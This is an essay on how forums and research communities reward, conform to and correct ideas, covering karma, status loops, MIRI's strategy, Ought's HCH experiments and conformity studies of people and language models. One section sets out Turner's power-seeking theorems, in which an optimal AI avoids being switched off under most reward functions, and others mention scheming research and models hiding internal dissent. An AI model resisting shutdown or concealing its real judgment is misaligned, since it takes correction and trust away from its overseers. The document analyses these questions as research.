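Shah may also have overstated how obvious his point was. The post's author replied that most of the DeepMind researchers had published on machine learning before and had still presented the result as novel. Shah accepted this as evidence against his claim that experts would find it obvious, but not as a reason to worry more about mesa-optimization. One reader who had called the result a big deal edited their comment to say they were now less sure. Shah asked people not to blame the author and was sorry to see the post downvoted.

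### Quick posts and laborious ones

Authors disagree about whether readers who can't check a post's reasoning at least reward the work that went into it. *Writing advice why people like your quick bullshit takes* (2025) comes from a coach at Inkhaven, an event whose participants publish a blog post every day for a month. Some participants told the coach, with mixed feelings, that the wrong piece had done well, while the carefully researched essays they had wanted to write for years went mostly unread. Another LessWrong author reported a strong negative correlation between the time a post took and the karma it got. They had just spent a month working full-time on two posts about social status, which scored 71 and 36.

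A commenter on *Writing advice why people like your quick bullshit takes* was confused by this, because the posts they put more effort into had noticeably received more attention. Another had mixed results, and listed six of their own high-effort posts, which scored 336, 295, 241, 57, 44 and 2. The average is about 163, the same as the score of one of their low-effort posts. With so few posts, chosen from memory, the match is a coincidence, but the spread is informative. The commenter noticed that they had written the three successful posts specifically for LessWrong, asking themselves how to present the idea in the way its readers would find most interesting. The post that scored 57 made a technical point about evolution that they considered quite important, but they suspected it mattered only to a few people.

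Voters seem to reward length more than effort. One user calculated that the average EA Forum post was 1,235 words long, while posts with at least 125 karma averaged 2,600. Another complained that a short post had almost no chance of a high score on LessWrong, even though one or two paragraphs could sum up many of the top posts. Readers can see a post's length at a glance, but they may not know how much work went into the argument.

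Authors can respond to karma without being cynical. Writing for one's readers is normally good advice, since an important idea does no good if nobody understands it. But an author who learns from karma learns what this audience enjoys, and will gradually choose subjects as well as phrasing to suit it.

### How status can feed on itself

One LessWrong user described how the same thing could happen to researchers' careers if people are bad at assessing alignment research. People would count research as good when high-status researchers said it was, and researchers would gain status by doing work that already counted as good. Newcomers would then aim for recognition instead of results. TurnTrout, who had proposed hiding early scores, reported experiences that fit this account. Several times he had apparently persuaded someone of one claim, and that it implied a second, unpopular claim, only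 to find that they still did not believe the second.

Such a loop can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose two approaches to alignment are equally good, 60% of established researchers prefer one of them, and each researcher honestly thinks better of work in their own approach. If a single established researcher, chosen at random, decides whether to promote each newcomer's work, the next generation will also be split 60 to 40. But if panels of three decide by majority vote, the favoured approach's share rises to 65% in the next generation, then to 72%, 80% and 90% in the generations after that, even though it has produced no better results. A forum score is more like the panel because it adds up many people's tastes, which is a reason to want some funders and mentors who ignore the score.

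Some people think this has already happened. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) discusses the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. It reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. The week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was effectively pulling back from some of its work in the area. If Hendrycks was right, the loop can break when a large organization looks at its results and changes course. People who already have status can also break it, as when Christiano's long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky did extremely well in the Review.

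Wentworth thinks the wrong ideas have won in alignment too. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared its researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He says they try a hard problem, find nowhere to start and turn to something easier, which then attracts more people. A commenter doubted this because people on the forums get credit for pointing out new difficulties. If Wentworth is right, though, alignment is a problem for the argument of his other essay, because for years it was the sort of small, clever community he expected to select ideas well.

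TurnTrout complained that many of the field's central ideas make no testable predictions until AI has already begun to take off. The user who described the loop suggested competitions in which judges compare two anonymous proposals and decide which has the better answer to each safety problem. The judges wouldn't see famous names, but they would still have learned from those same people what a good answer looks like.

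### What a shared outlook leaves out

A community whose members agree about what is interesting may not notice what it never discusses. Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder also pays for much AI safety work, describes researchers who live, work and socialize together in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco area. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability don't read their work and so reinvent existing methods. Other critics compare research on *scheming* (an AI system pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own goals) to the ape language studies of fifty years ago, when researchers who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what they saw. These critics want stricter evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

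David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety, once asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because outsiders are the most likely to object to what everyone in the group takes for granted.

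Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes a similar complaint about politics. It argues that the field has neglected people whom AI already affects, such as graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi. It also cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts described their community's mistakes. They complained mainly that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Insiders evidently recognize the problem, but recognizing it doesn't give them the opinions they are missing.

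There is a good case for some insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. A more fundamental reason is that specialists can't get far if they have to defend their starting points to every newcomer. Physicists don't start each paper by arguing that atoms exist. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would settle on a shared framework of this kind and then progress much faster. By the end of 2024, he had basically given up on that hope.

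The commentator Anton Leicht defends specialization on political grounds. He fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's worries about AI will lose sight of the risk of extinction and waste its experts' credibility. In the example with 1,000 readers, he would not want the post that 80% can judge to crowd out the one that 10% can. But he also told Transformer that there was a huge gap between what insiders know and what everyone else knows, and that he had no solution.

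Shared assumptions are more useful when they have already survived tests. Physicists can take atoms for granted because many experiments would have had different results if atoms didn't exist. Alignment researchers had to choose many of their assumptions before there were any AI systems to test them on, so their agreement may only reflect what kind of people joined the field.

### An audience of one

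In HCH, an answer has to satisfy only the copy who asked for it. That copy wants the answer, has the right background by construction, and will not mark it down for being dull or narrow. The specialist post would be judged on its merits, because Hugh would ask for it when he needed it and nobody would compare it with a post about fonts. The loop also cannot start, because there is no status to gain.

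HCH is still limited by its median researcher, though, because the median, best and worst researchers are all copies of Hugh. If Hugh is excellent at statistics, no copy will be misled by the noisy study, but if he is bad at it, any of them may be.

Persuasive but wrong answers can also win in HCH. In *leogao's shortform*, leogao recalled once preparing a case so thoroughly that nobody could find a hole in it. The listeners still weren't convinced, which baffled leogao at the time, but they turned out to be right. leogao guesses that with enough preparation and motivation, someone can build such a case for any false belief, and that a committed flat-earther could probably exhaust most people's counterarguments.

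A copy in HCH has no motive to prepare such a case, which removes much of the danger. The danger that Christiano saw in brute-force search remains, and it can be large. Suppose a question has one sound argument, which would convince him, and 1,000 unsound ones, each with a 1% chance of convincing him. About ten of the unsound arguments will convince him, so if he picks at random among the convincing ones, he will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Even if each unsound argument has only a 0.1% chance of convincing him, his chances of being right are roughly even.

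leogao's listeners avoided the mistake because they trusted a general sense that the conclusion was wrong more than their failure to refute it. Hugh could do the same, but he would then sometimes reject a sound argument for a surprising conclusion, and much of the case for worrying about AI once looked like that to most people who heard it.

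## Public commitment and changing one's mind

Someone who defends a claim on LessWrong can drop it later, but the old post stays up, along with its critics' comments. This may make people stubborn, but it may also keep them independent, since it is awkward to drift towards the majority when anyone can read one's first opinion. Social psychologists found good evidence of the second effect in the 1950s.

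### Writing the answer down first

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 students in New York which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, and in an earlier version people working alone averaged less than one mistake. Here each student also learned what three other people had supposedly answered, and on 24 of the 36 trials all three gave the same wrong answer.

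In the face-to-face version, the other three sat in the room and worked for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, who pressed buttons to answer, and an assistant controlled the lights that supposedly showed the other answers. Some students also wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's. They used a toy writing pad that they wiped after each trial, a sheet of paper that they left unsigned and threw away, or a sheet that they signed and handed in. These are the average numbers of trials, out of 24, on which students went along with the wrong answer:

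| | Nothing written | Erasable pad | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Face to face | 7.08 | not tried | 1.67 | 2.52 |

Writing an answer on paper cut conformity by roughly two thirds to three quarters, and signing it did not reduce conformity further. Writing on an erasable pad had a smaller effect. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with an unsigned sheet still felt somebody might see it, so even unsigned answers may have reduced conformity partly because students imagined someone reading them. Each figure comes from only 11 to 13 students.

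In another anonymous version, the students wrote nothing down but belonged to a team, and the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. They went along with the wrong answer an average of 12.47 times, more than twice as often as students without a team, although the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the 15 said they felt obligated to their teammates. A forum whose members think they are trying to save the world together probably resembles this team more than a room of strangers.

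Deutsch and Gerard thought that writing a judgment down made it "less tentative and less subject to change". This stability helped in their experiment because the students' first answers were nearly always right, so they could not have measured the harm of sticking to a wrong one. On a harder question, a first opinion might be right 60% of the time, and an opinion formed after hearing all the arguments 80% of the time. Someone who keeps their first opinion in half of all cases, whatever the arguments, would then be right only 70% of the time.

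Other people still benefit from seeing an opinion that someone formed alone, because such opinions prevent cascades. The problem arises when that person treats the record of their earlier opinion as a promise to keep holding it.

Giving in once may also make it easier to give in again. Half the students started with a harder round, in which the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered. Over the whole experiment, these students conformed more often than the others, an average of 5.71 times against 4.12.

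### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, spent years proving theorems about whether AI systems would seek power. The best-known paper, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), concerns reward functions, which are rules that score each outcome, and optimal policies, which are ways of behaving that get the highest possible score.

The idea works with only four outcomes. An AI can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or it can stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to distribute four different scores among the four outcomes. The top score goes to being switched off in 6 of them and to one of the other outcomes in 18. An AI that always gets the best outcome will therefore avoid being switched off under three quarters of these reward functions. If staying on leads to n outcomes instead of three, the share is

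n / (n + 1)

which is 99% when n is 99. Turner and his colleagues proved more general results of this kind for simplified environments in which the AI can observe everything. "Power" in these results means keeping options open.

This is basically a counting argument. An AI that always chose the *worst* outcome would also stay on three quarters of the time, because the lowest score is equally likely to belong to any outcome. A second paper, with Prasad Tadepalli, used this to drop the requirement that the AI behave optimally. It covers, for example, an AI that thinks of a few plans at random and picks the best. The AI only has to be retargetable, meaning that a different goal would redirect its choices.

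In practice, engineers use rewards to train a neural network, rather than drawing a reward function at random and computing the optimal policy. The network may end up with habits that earned reward in training without trying to get reward. Richard Ngo made a version of this objection to Turner in an early exchange on the forum. He pointed out that the optimal human would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do. Turner replied that a simplified model is a normal first step, like a physicist treating a cow as a sphere. Ngo answered that this cow had infinite weight, so the model was predicting a black hole. He then mostly left the discussion to write up his arguments in a more general form.

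In a note he later added to the exchange, Turner wrote that Ngo had been very right, that "Not listening to you about this point was a serious error", and that the error had made his work much less impactful. On his website he said that the first paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the thing a trained AI pursues, and that the second does so less strongly. Whenever he imagined posting the second paper, he felt that it would make the confusion worse. He did not issue a full retraction. He added disclaimers to the first paper but is still proud of it, and he thinks the theorems are informative about systems that choose plans for their consequences.

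Turner's general correction, "Reward is not the optimization target", came fifth in LessWrong's Review of 2022 posts. His remarks about his own theorems are much easier to miss, since they are in a parenthesis in an old thread, on a page about a different paper and in a revised version of a paper that many people had already read. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, still treated the theorems as serious support for the case that AI threatens humanity's survival. He rejected them on his own grounds, arguing that they fail to show that AI systems with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity. In one forum discussion, a participant agreed to add a caveat to a document that listed the theorems, but only after someone raised Turner's doubts. Nobody seems to have counted how many people who cite the theorems mention those doubts.

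Turner's public position may have made him slower to change his mind, but he also had an ordinary reason to resist, since simple models often turn out to be useful. The thread does show that the right objection can be public from the start and still not prevail.

### MIRI's plan to build a friendly superintelligence

MIRI has admitted some large mistakes in print. According to its own 2024 history, MIRI set out in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky then decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its director, Nate Soares, wrote that a research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

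Between these two episodes, MIRI had another plan, which was to build a "Friendly AI" (a superintelligence with good values), possibly by itself and with a small team. The documents are vague about how official this was. MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then the director, was less confident that MIRI should attempt it. They compromised on a mission statement about ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, which gave readers no sign of the disagreement.

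Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that people could have seen at the time that the plan to build Friendly AI was bad, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. It depended on controversial philosophy, it would have given a few people enormous power, and most of the world would not have agreed to it. He added that a small team could never be sure it had found every hidden safety problem, so only a reckless team would switch the AI on, and the plan was pointless for a careful one.

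Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, replied that MIRI's supporters had never thought the plan was good, only better than the alternatives. Whoever builds a superintelligence will face most of the same problems, so listing the plan's faults doesn't show that it is a bad choice unless there is a rival plan to compare it with. This seems right, though Dai did have a rival plan, which was to delay AI and first find ways to produce more human geniuses.

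The plan came up again in 2026, when Dai raised it in the top comment under Ngo's retrospective, the one that so frustrated Ngo. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI had still been planning this in 2016. Dai replied that the plan had existed around 2013 and that he couldn't remember or find any clear retraction until much later. He also cited a former employee's account of MIRI recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would perform one decisive task. MIRI apparently did not announce this change.

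MIRI's history does not help much here. It describes the years from about 2006 to 2012 as a time of building communities and the years after 2013 as a time of theoretical research, with no phase for building Friendly AI. It also recommends that the institute simply drop any old ideas that prove mistaken. That is a healthy attitude for the institute, but it is less helpful to people who adopted the strategy because Yudkowsky believed in it, since they need to be told that he no longer does.

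Ngo defended the plan on the grounds that it "failed gracefully". Its first step was to develop a theory of how intelligent agents work, whereas other organizations spent a lot of money and computing power on systems they didn't understand. If that step failed, nobody would build anything. If it succeeded, MIRI would understand the situation much better and could reconsider what to do next.

This describes what happened fairly well. But Dai had already written in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the world was lucky MIRI's ideas were so far from working, because if they had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world. A plan like this fails safely only if it fails early and obviously. It is dangerous if the theory looks finished but contains a mistake nobody has noticed, and a small, secretive team that has spent fifteen years on the theory would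 be badly placed to find that mistake.

### The conversations of 2021

In late 2021, MIRI published transcripts of long written conversations between Yudkowsky and several other researchers, including Ngo, Christiano and Cotra. They argued about how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI would improve. People still disagree about whether public debates like these change minds, and what the participants did next could support either answer.

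Half a year later, Christiano still listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. But they had found one question whose outcome could count against one of them. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it. Someone who had trusted the two men's views of AI progress equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky's by about two to one. This is modest evidence from such a long argument, and other evidence favours Christiano. Ngo, for instance, thinks events have vindicated Christiano's prediction of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally expected.

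Ngo is also the participant who has visibly changed his position. In 2021 he argued against Yudkowsky and, by his own account, was fairly dismissive of MIRI's theoretical research. About three years later he took up that kind of research himself. He attributes this to his reflections on how the field went wrong, so the 2021 conversations may have had little to do with it. But Turner also needed a long time to accept what Ngo had told him. If arguments take this long to change minds, people who look for changes right after a debate will conclude that it achieved nothing.

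People change their minds faster on questions of fact. Dai's essay on Friendly AI at first said that MIRI had planned to "take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, objected that this was not the plan he remembered, and Dai changed the wording to "world-altering". Habryka then reread some of the old threads and became more convinced that people had argued for building such an AI. Ngo had asked Dai for a source, and the second part of Ngo's retrospective says that MIRI had tried to build AGI itself, citing Dai.

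MIRI thought its writing from 2021 and 2022 had helped communicate its perspective, which is not the same as persuading people. Its experience outside the field was more encouraging. In 2023, the public and policymakers were more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected. ChatGPT had just made AI look much more powerful, and that may be the whole explanation. But these listeners also had no published position to defend, which should have made them easier to persuade if Deutsch and Gerard's results apply here.

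### Why the field kept its bets

Ngo's retrospective is about why alignment researchers stuck with strategies that he thinks backfired. They wanted alignment to advance faster than AI's general capabilities. Instead, in his account, they helped found the leading AI companies and develop the methods behind ChatGPT. He calls this "pessimization", the tendency of people to produce the opposite of their stated goals.

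The first part describes people who changed a conclusion but kept the habit that had misled them. Holden Karnofsky heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and discounted them for eight years, largely because MIRI had no impressive endorsements. He changed his mind after prestigious people began to take the arguments seriously, and Open Philanthropy started to fund the field. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI. Ngo sees the same reliance on prestige in these later decisions.

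In the second part, *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo blames two things. One is a style of reasoning in which people justify a project by its likely effect on the future. The future could go in so many ways that almost anyone can find a scenario in which their own project helps. For example, some people argued that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements and prevent a more dangerous jump later. They applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back. Ngo objects that nothing is left to hold it back once safety researchers have found a reason to speed up everything.

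The other is fear of criticizing powerful people in public. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed some of OpenAI's plans internally, but found no public criticism by him from his time there. Christiano's successful predictions then made the company's whole strategy look better than Ngo thinks it deserved. The best evidence in *What just happened?* is Ngo's disclosure of one of his own votes, which nobody else can see. When he went back to an old critical post by Adam Shimi, he discovered that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid that the field would alienate OpenAI.

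The main objection is that this psychology may not be needed to explain what happened. One commenter suggested that improving AI was much easier than aligning it, and that any warning about AGI was bound to inspire some people to build it. On that view, the field could have reasoned impeccably and ended up in the same place, and it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake. Another commenter went further and said that events had vindicated the approach of Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, more than anyone else's. If so, psychology isn't needed to explain why people stuck with that approach.

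Ngo can accept part of this objection. He agrees that Christiano was right to expect AGI to come from scaled-up versions of existing methods, but says that a correct forecast does not justify a research strategy. The objection may explain the outcome without weakening his evidence about fear, since researchers could have been too frightened to speak and also had nothing to say that would have changed much. Nobody seems to have compared people who had publicly backed OpenAI with similar people who had kept quiet, which would show whether commitment made a difference.

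If Ngo is right, the field needs people willing to say what they already know, but if Dai is right that people are simply bad at strategy, many of them lack that knowledge.

### Retractions nobody wrote

These cases are all visible because somebody wrote about them. The number of retractions is a very poor measure of how well a forum corrects itself, because authors can stop believing a post without saying so, and those who were right have nothing to retract.

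If 30 of the 100 posts on a forum are wrong, half of their authors eventually realize it, and a third of those say so publicly, readers will see five retractions. If only 10 of the 100 posts on a second forum are wrong, half of their authors realize it, and all of those say so, readers will also see five. The second forum is far better both at being right and at admitting mistakes, so the number of retractions alone doesn't show how well a forum does at either.

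The count can also be unfair to individuals. Turner's admission makes his record look worse than that of a researcher who made the same mistake and moved on to another subject. If readers judge people by their known errors, they will most trust those who were right and those who kept quiet, and will have trouble telling them apart. MIRI's 2020 statement about its failed research should help its reputation more than hurt it, since few research organizations publish anything like it.

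When people change their minds without writing it down, the history of their views also becomes harder to check. Dai remarked in his essay on Friendly AI that something that had been common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier now took hard-to-find evidence to establish. A short note about the change at the top of an old post would help, and unlike a comment further down, it would reach people who follow a link to the post years later.

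### Starting afresh in HCH

Copies in HCH have none of these difficulties, because each one starts afresh, with no earlier posts to defend and no employer to offend. If one copy has rejected an objection, Hugh can put it to another that has not already argued against it.

But the new copy also has no memory of having been wrong. Turner wrote that he thought about his exchange with Ngo several times before he changed his mind, while a copy exists for only a day or so. If an objection strikes Hugh as weak when he first hears it, it will probably strike every copy as weak, because they are all hearing it for the first time. The shared memory in strong HCH could hold a list of past mistakes, though copies who read it would presumably also read the earlier conclusions and might defer to them.

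If Hugh asks five copies a question and they all agree, he is in much the same position as the anonymous students who had written nothing down. He could protect himself by noting his own guess before he asks, but the note would disappear along with him as soon as he answered, so it would be more like the erasable pad than the sheet of paper.

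## Deliberation without an audience: Ought's experiments

In HCH, where Hugh consults copies of himself, nobody has a reputation to protect or an audience to please. From its early days until about 2020, Ought studied how well people reason under roughly those conditions. Its volunteers worked on small pieces of a problem, mostly without seeing the rest, and nobody upvoted them. These experiments seem to be the closest anyone has come to running HCH with people.

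Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a version of HCH's tree in which each copy has 15 minutes and can hand out 100 tasks. The copies two levels down do about 2,500 hours of work in total, more than a person does in a year. Ought wanted to know how much those hours can accomplish if nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

Ought used people because the AI systems of the time could not do open-ended reasoning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) recommended this approach more generally. If people play the part of the AI, researchers can test how well a safety scheme works with human judgment before anyone can build the AI.

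### Ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for a relay, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. After ten minutes, the next player took over with the first player's notes and code, and so on. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

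The players solved only four of the 40 puzzles they started, but they worked for just 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per puzzle. One person might have needed that long even without having to read anyone else's notes.

Players spent much of their time reading the notes. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest relay had 41 players, who made substantial progress but missed a mistake in one line of code, which is probably why they didn't get the answer. Forum readers also miss errors, but a motivated reader can spend a weekend looking for them.

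Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone. Ought (2018) noted that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it was hard to blame the failures on dividing the work. The relay also imitated HCH only loosely, because players could see everything their predecessors had written, as in a comment thread without votes.

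Another project that year kept the branches separate. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one piece of a question, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or divide it further. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

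That makes the method at least six times slower than working alone. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the experiments had probably not yet reached the hard part. It described the approach as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### Judging answers piece by piece

In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to checking them. *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a new judge had to decide which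 expert's reply to believe.

Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win. They found some, but many of these depended on the rules of the game or on the texts being album reviews. In one game, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so Ought began giving the same piece to several people and letting them vote. This voting was better than LessWrong's because each voter was meant to judge the piece without knowing what the others thought.

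The last experiment, which Ought (2020) reported in detail, used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a short argument for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Other people then judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, with these results:

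| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim, with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| A longer argument, divided into steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With the longer arguments, only one false claim passed, but more than half of the true ones failed. This is predictable when every step has to pass. If a sound step passes 80% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41% of the time.

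Even these modest figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the thresholds for passing a step after seeing the judgments. With two other settings, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results do not show that longer arguments worked better than short ones. Ought's staff also wrote the claims, knowing the experiment's purpose.

The mistakes show a drawback of isolation. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, such as a mention that one character was a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. Anyone who had read the review could have corrected the judges in one sentence, and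 on a forum somebody probably would have.

Ought hoped to move on to deeper arguments and collections of books, but it seems to have published no further experiments of this kind. It turned to Elicit, a tool that first helped forecasters and later researchers reviewing scientific papers. Ought also applied the approach to AI systems, publishing software and a tutorial for dividing a question among many calls to a language model. According to Ought (2023), Elicit became a separate company in September 2023 and took most of the staff. Christiano was one of the three directors who approved the sale. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, and its experiments had not settled whether people can reason this way.

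### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth thought the answer had been obvious. In a deliberately uncharitable 2022 post, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly humans divide intellectual work. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, so staffing HCH with well-meaning copies would not fix much. The difficulty is knowing how to divide an unfamiliar problem so that the pieces fit back together.

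One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the two of them would together. An engineer agreed in the comments, saying that the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, and that only someone who understands both will think of it.

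Wentworth had also heard from a relay player that progress mostly did not build up until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. Rohin Shah had predicted a very similar result before anyone played, yet he was more hopeful about HCH. He thought the players could have done much better with a system agreed in advance. A company would have to teach such a system to every employee, whereas identical copies need to learn it only once. The copies also share goals, which should reduce office politics.

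Shah also argued that if each copy asks two questions, a tree with 100 levels contains more than 10³⁰ copies, and 48 hours of volunteers' time is little evidence of what that many copies could do. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies generally get worse as they grow, and that hoping for a sudden improvement at an enormous size is not a reason to expect one.

Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, asked why unlimited free labour from people with identical values would still fail the way companies do. Economists mostly attribute such failures to people wanting different things. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone schemed for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

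Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents were honest and trusted each other, but they spent hours a week negotiating which risks were acceptable. Then they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiation stopped. Residents could now see from the price what their choices cost everyone else. Karma is a much cruder signal, but authors can also use it to learn something about what other people need, which copies of Hugh would have to find out by asking.

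Wentworth seems right that dividing hard problems among people is difficult, and Ought's results are what he would have expected. But the trials were short, and most relay players had little practice. Slowness also doesn't count against HCH as a definition of considered judgment, whether an answer takes six times as long or a million times as long. The definition fails only if there are questions that people can't answer however much they divide them, and none of the experiments ran long enough to find one.

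Wentworth thought that copies of himself arranged in a tree would politely refuse to take part. If left to organize themselves, he thought, they would form small teams, offer bounties for solving problems and talk to each other on forums like LessWrong.

### When the participants are language models

Language models are better suited than volunteers to play the copies. A program can start any number of identical instances of a model, and their answers can't affect their careers because they have none. Developers often have several models debate a question, hoping they will correct each other, but a model that can see other models' answers may simply adopt them.

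*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tests 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered again after being told that several other models all preferred a different answer. When the group was wrong, the models gave up correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact in their own words.

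Some of them may have changed only what they said. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) tested whether four models internally represented the intermediate fact behind their first answer. Models that gave in to the majority often still represented that fact, even when Ni hid their earlier answer from them. Agreement among models can therefore hide dissent, as it did with the commenter who appeared to agree with Yudkowsky but had a private list of disagreements.

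Ni also found a result similar to that of the 1950s experiments in which students conformed less if they had written their answer down. One small model conformed on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. A fresh copy with no record of its own opinion may be easily swayed, although these figures come from a single model.

Some of this yielding is useful. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates it from ordinary second thoughts by first asking models to reconsider alone. When models that kept their answers then saw the other models' answers, without reasons, they switched to one of them 29.3% of the time. When at least one of the others was right, these switches corrected more mistakes than they introduced. The remedies that help models resist a wrong group also make them worse at learning from a right one, which is the trade-off named in the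 title of the 23-model study.

Plain HCH isolates its branches, so they can't conform to one another, but they also can't correct one another's mistakes. These experiments also can't show how often identical models would make the same mistake without contact, and isolation wouldn't prevent such shared errors.

### Why less communication can help

A group can also restrict communication without stopping it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 that this can help a scientific community find the right answer. In his model, scientists choose between two methods, always use the one that currently looks better to them, and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. When all the scientists saw each other's results, they reached agreement faster but settled on the worse method more often. An early run of bad luck with the better method could lead all of them to abandon it, and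 no one then produced the results that would have revealed the mistake.

To see the size of the effect in a simplified case, suppose an old method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. Four groups each try the new method three times and abandon it if it works no more than once.

- If the groups pool their 12 results before deciding, there is a 16% chance that they all abandon the better method.
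- If each group decides on its own results, it has a 35% chance of abandoning the better method. But the chance that all four do so is only 1.5%, so somebody will almost certainly continue and can persuade the others later.

One drawback of independence is that if the new method actually works only 40% of the time, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the separate groups will keep using it for a while.

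Zollman's result holds only if people stop learning about a method once they abandon it, nobody keeps testing an unpopular method just in case, and the groups eventually hear from each other. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that the benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data and only a small difference between the methods. With more scientists, more data or a larger difference, full communication is about as reliable and much faster. Zollman later found that stubborn scientists can also keep a good option from being abandoned, but that combining stubbornness with poor communication preserves bad options for too long.

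Alignment research meets some of these conditions. The field was small for most of its history, evidence arrives slowly, and an agenda that nobody works on produces no results. These are reasons to let a few groups work for a year or two without watching each other's karma. But Zollman's scientists get results from the world, which eventually expose a bad method as they accumulate. A group that only exchanges arguments may have no such check, in which case isolation would protect its bad ideas as much as its good ones.

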